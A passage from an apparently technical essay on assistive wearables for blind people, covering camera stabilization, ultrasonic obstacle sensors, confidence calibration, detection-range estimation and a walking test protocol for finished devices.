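Optical stabilization moves the lens or sensor to cancel the camera's rotation during the exposure. Its range of movement is limited, so it suits the gentle sway of walking better than a deliberate turn of the head. Electronic stabilization shifts and crops frames after the camera has taken them. This makes the video look steadier and may help a tracker, but it does not remove the blur within each frame. Cropping also removes the edges of the picture, where people at the wearer's side and the ground ahead appear.

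Another option is to skip the blurred frames. *Video Deblurring by Sharpness Prior Detection and Edge Information* (2025) uses a simple statistical model to pick out sharp frames in a video, then uses them to repair the others. It worked better than a more complex neural network. A wearable could also use its gyroscope to choose the frame with the least rotation. Choosing the best of three frames at 30 frames a second delays the result by up to 67 ms, during which an oncoming scooter gets about half a metre closer. If the wearer's head is turning throughout all three frames, they will all be blurred.

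When a wearer wants something read or identified, a delay of a second is harmless, so the device can wait for a good frame and help the wearer get one. A small detector on the device can check many times a second whether a packet's label is in view and tell the wearer to move left or hold the packet farther away. Once the picture is good, the device sends it to the slower VLM. Blind users of the AI tools in Garg and colleagues' survey got least help with hand position and distance, so guidance could usefully start with those. Constant instructions would be a bad idea on a busy street, where the wearer needs to listen to the traffic.

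### Sensors that measure distance directly

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a pulse of sound too high to hear and times the echo. It works in total darkness, and motion blur doesn't affect it. It can't distinguish a person from a post, but that hardly matters when the obstacle is one step away.

*Intelligent Head-Mounted Obstacle Avoidance Wearable for the Blind and Visually Impaired* (Xu, Song and Wang, 2023) describes a headset with ten such sensors, which together weigh less than 90 g. Nine have a range of 4 m and cover 15 degrees each, and the tenth reaches 5 m. Four point at upper obstacles and five at lower ones. A small Raspberry Pi computer processes the data, together with readings of the head's movement. These readings matter because a wearer who glances sideways in a corridor points the sensors at a wall that isn't in the way.

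At a walking speed of 1.3 m/s, a range of 4 m gives three seconds of warning before a fixed obstacle. An oncoming scooter would cover the same gap in 0.6 s, so a camera is still necessary for fast hazards. Xu and colleagues collected their data from three sighted people in one indoor corridor, so there is little evidence of how the sensor would perform in wind, rain or crowds. Sound can also glance off a smooth surface at an angle and never return to the sensor, and a sensor that faces forwards can't detect a hole or a downward step.

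Depth cameras give a much more detailed picture. Some compare the views from two lenses, so they need light and visible texture. Others project infrared light and work in the dark, but bright sunlight can drown out their signal. Xu and colleagues chose ultrasound partly because camera systems need so much computing.

### Admitting that the picture is poor

A confidence score is trustworthy if it matches how often the detector is right. For example, about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Image degradation can make scores too low or too high. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests, rain pushed many correct detections below the confidence threshold, while glare raised hundreds of false ones above it.

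A device could lower its threshold in rain and raise it in glare. The detectors would then find some of the people they had missed, but in the dimmest light they found almost nobody at any threshold.

A more basic limitation of confidence scores is that the detector assigns them only to the boxes it draws, so a person it misses gets no score. To warn of possible misses, a device therefore has to assess the image itself.

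A device can easily estimate its detection range for each frame from the camera's exposure time and signal amplification, and from the turning speed measured by the gyroscope. As a purely hypothetical example, suppose a detector tolerates blur up to a fifth of a person's width. With an exposure of 1/60 s, it could detect people up to 20 m away during steady walking, when the head turns at 17 degrees a second, but only up to about 3 m away during an average head turn. Shortening the exposure to 1/240 s would increase the range during the same head turn to 13 m.

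The limits should be based on measured recall, because a picture's appearance is a poor guide and existing quality-rating programs did badly on VizWiz. A check based only on movement and amplification would miss fog, so the device also needs to measure contrast. It also needs to detect a sleeve or a strand of hair across the lens.

A distinct vibration when the estimated range falls below a few metres, and another when it recovers, would be enough for the wearer. People would soon ignore an alert that came at every turn of the head, so the device should wait until the problem has lasted about a second.

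A VLM can answer that it can't tell, but models differ in how often they do, as Vohra and Xu found with Gemini and Claude. A company should repeat this kind of test whenever it changes the model its glasses use.

### A test protocol for a finished device

None of these remedies reliably has the same effect on different detectors or cameras, so a maker has to test the complete device. The test needs to measure recall for each kind of hazard at each distance, walking speed and lighting condition, with the false-alarm rate held constant.

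| What varies | Suggested values |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Standing person, oncoming cyclist, bollard, head-height branch, kerb or downward step, low bench |
| Distance | 1.25–2.5 m, 2.5–5 m, 5–10 m, 10–20 m |
| Light | Daylight, low sun ahead, street-lit night, unlit path |
| Movement | 0.4 m/s, 1.1 m/s, 1.1 m/s with head turns |

The two speeds come from measurements that Xu and colleagues cite for blind adults, who walked at about 1.1 m/s on a clear path and 0.4 m/s with a cane among obstacles.

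Testers should first set the false-alarm rate by wearing the device on ordinary walks, including streets with no hazards, and adjusting its thresholds until it gives, say, one false alarm every ten minutes. Five hours of walking would then produce about 30 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. A rate per minute is a better measure here than precision, which depends on how many real hazards are present. The thresholds should then stay fixed for every other test, because a wearer can't adjust them at dusk.

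Next, the testers approach each hazard from 20 m away, so that one walk covers all four distance bands. Six hazards, four kinds of light and three kinds of movement make 72 combinations. With 30 approaches for each combination, the testers make 2,160 approaches, which take about 26 hours of walking, including 15 seconds to walk back each time. A small team could do this in a couple of weeks.

Each approach should count once per distance band, however many frames the camera records, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Thirty approaches are enough to reveal serious weaknesses but can't prove that a device is safe. A device that detects a bollard on all 30 approaches could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 approaches without a miss.

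A detection should count only if the wearer hears or feels the alert before leaving the distance band, so that the result includes every delay that a test on stored images leaves out. *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) treats image preparation, detection and final processing as separate sources of delay, and logging each one would show a maker how much it adds. The device should run for at least half an hour before the test, because small processors slow down when they get hot. If the device uses a server, some of the walks should take place where the signal is weak.

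The trials must use streets that the developers did not use for training or for setting the thresholds. Sighted staff can do the early rounds, but blind people should do the last ones, since they may hold their heads and aim the camera differently. They should walk with their canes, and the trials should use padded obstacles and keep a guide nearby. The testers should save the raw frames and gyroscope readings from every walk. The maker can then run each new version of the detector on the recordings, and repeat only a sample of the walks to check the delays.
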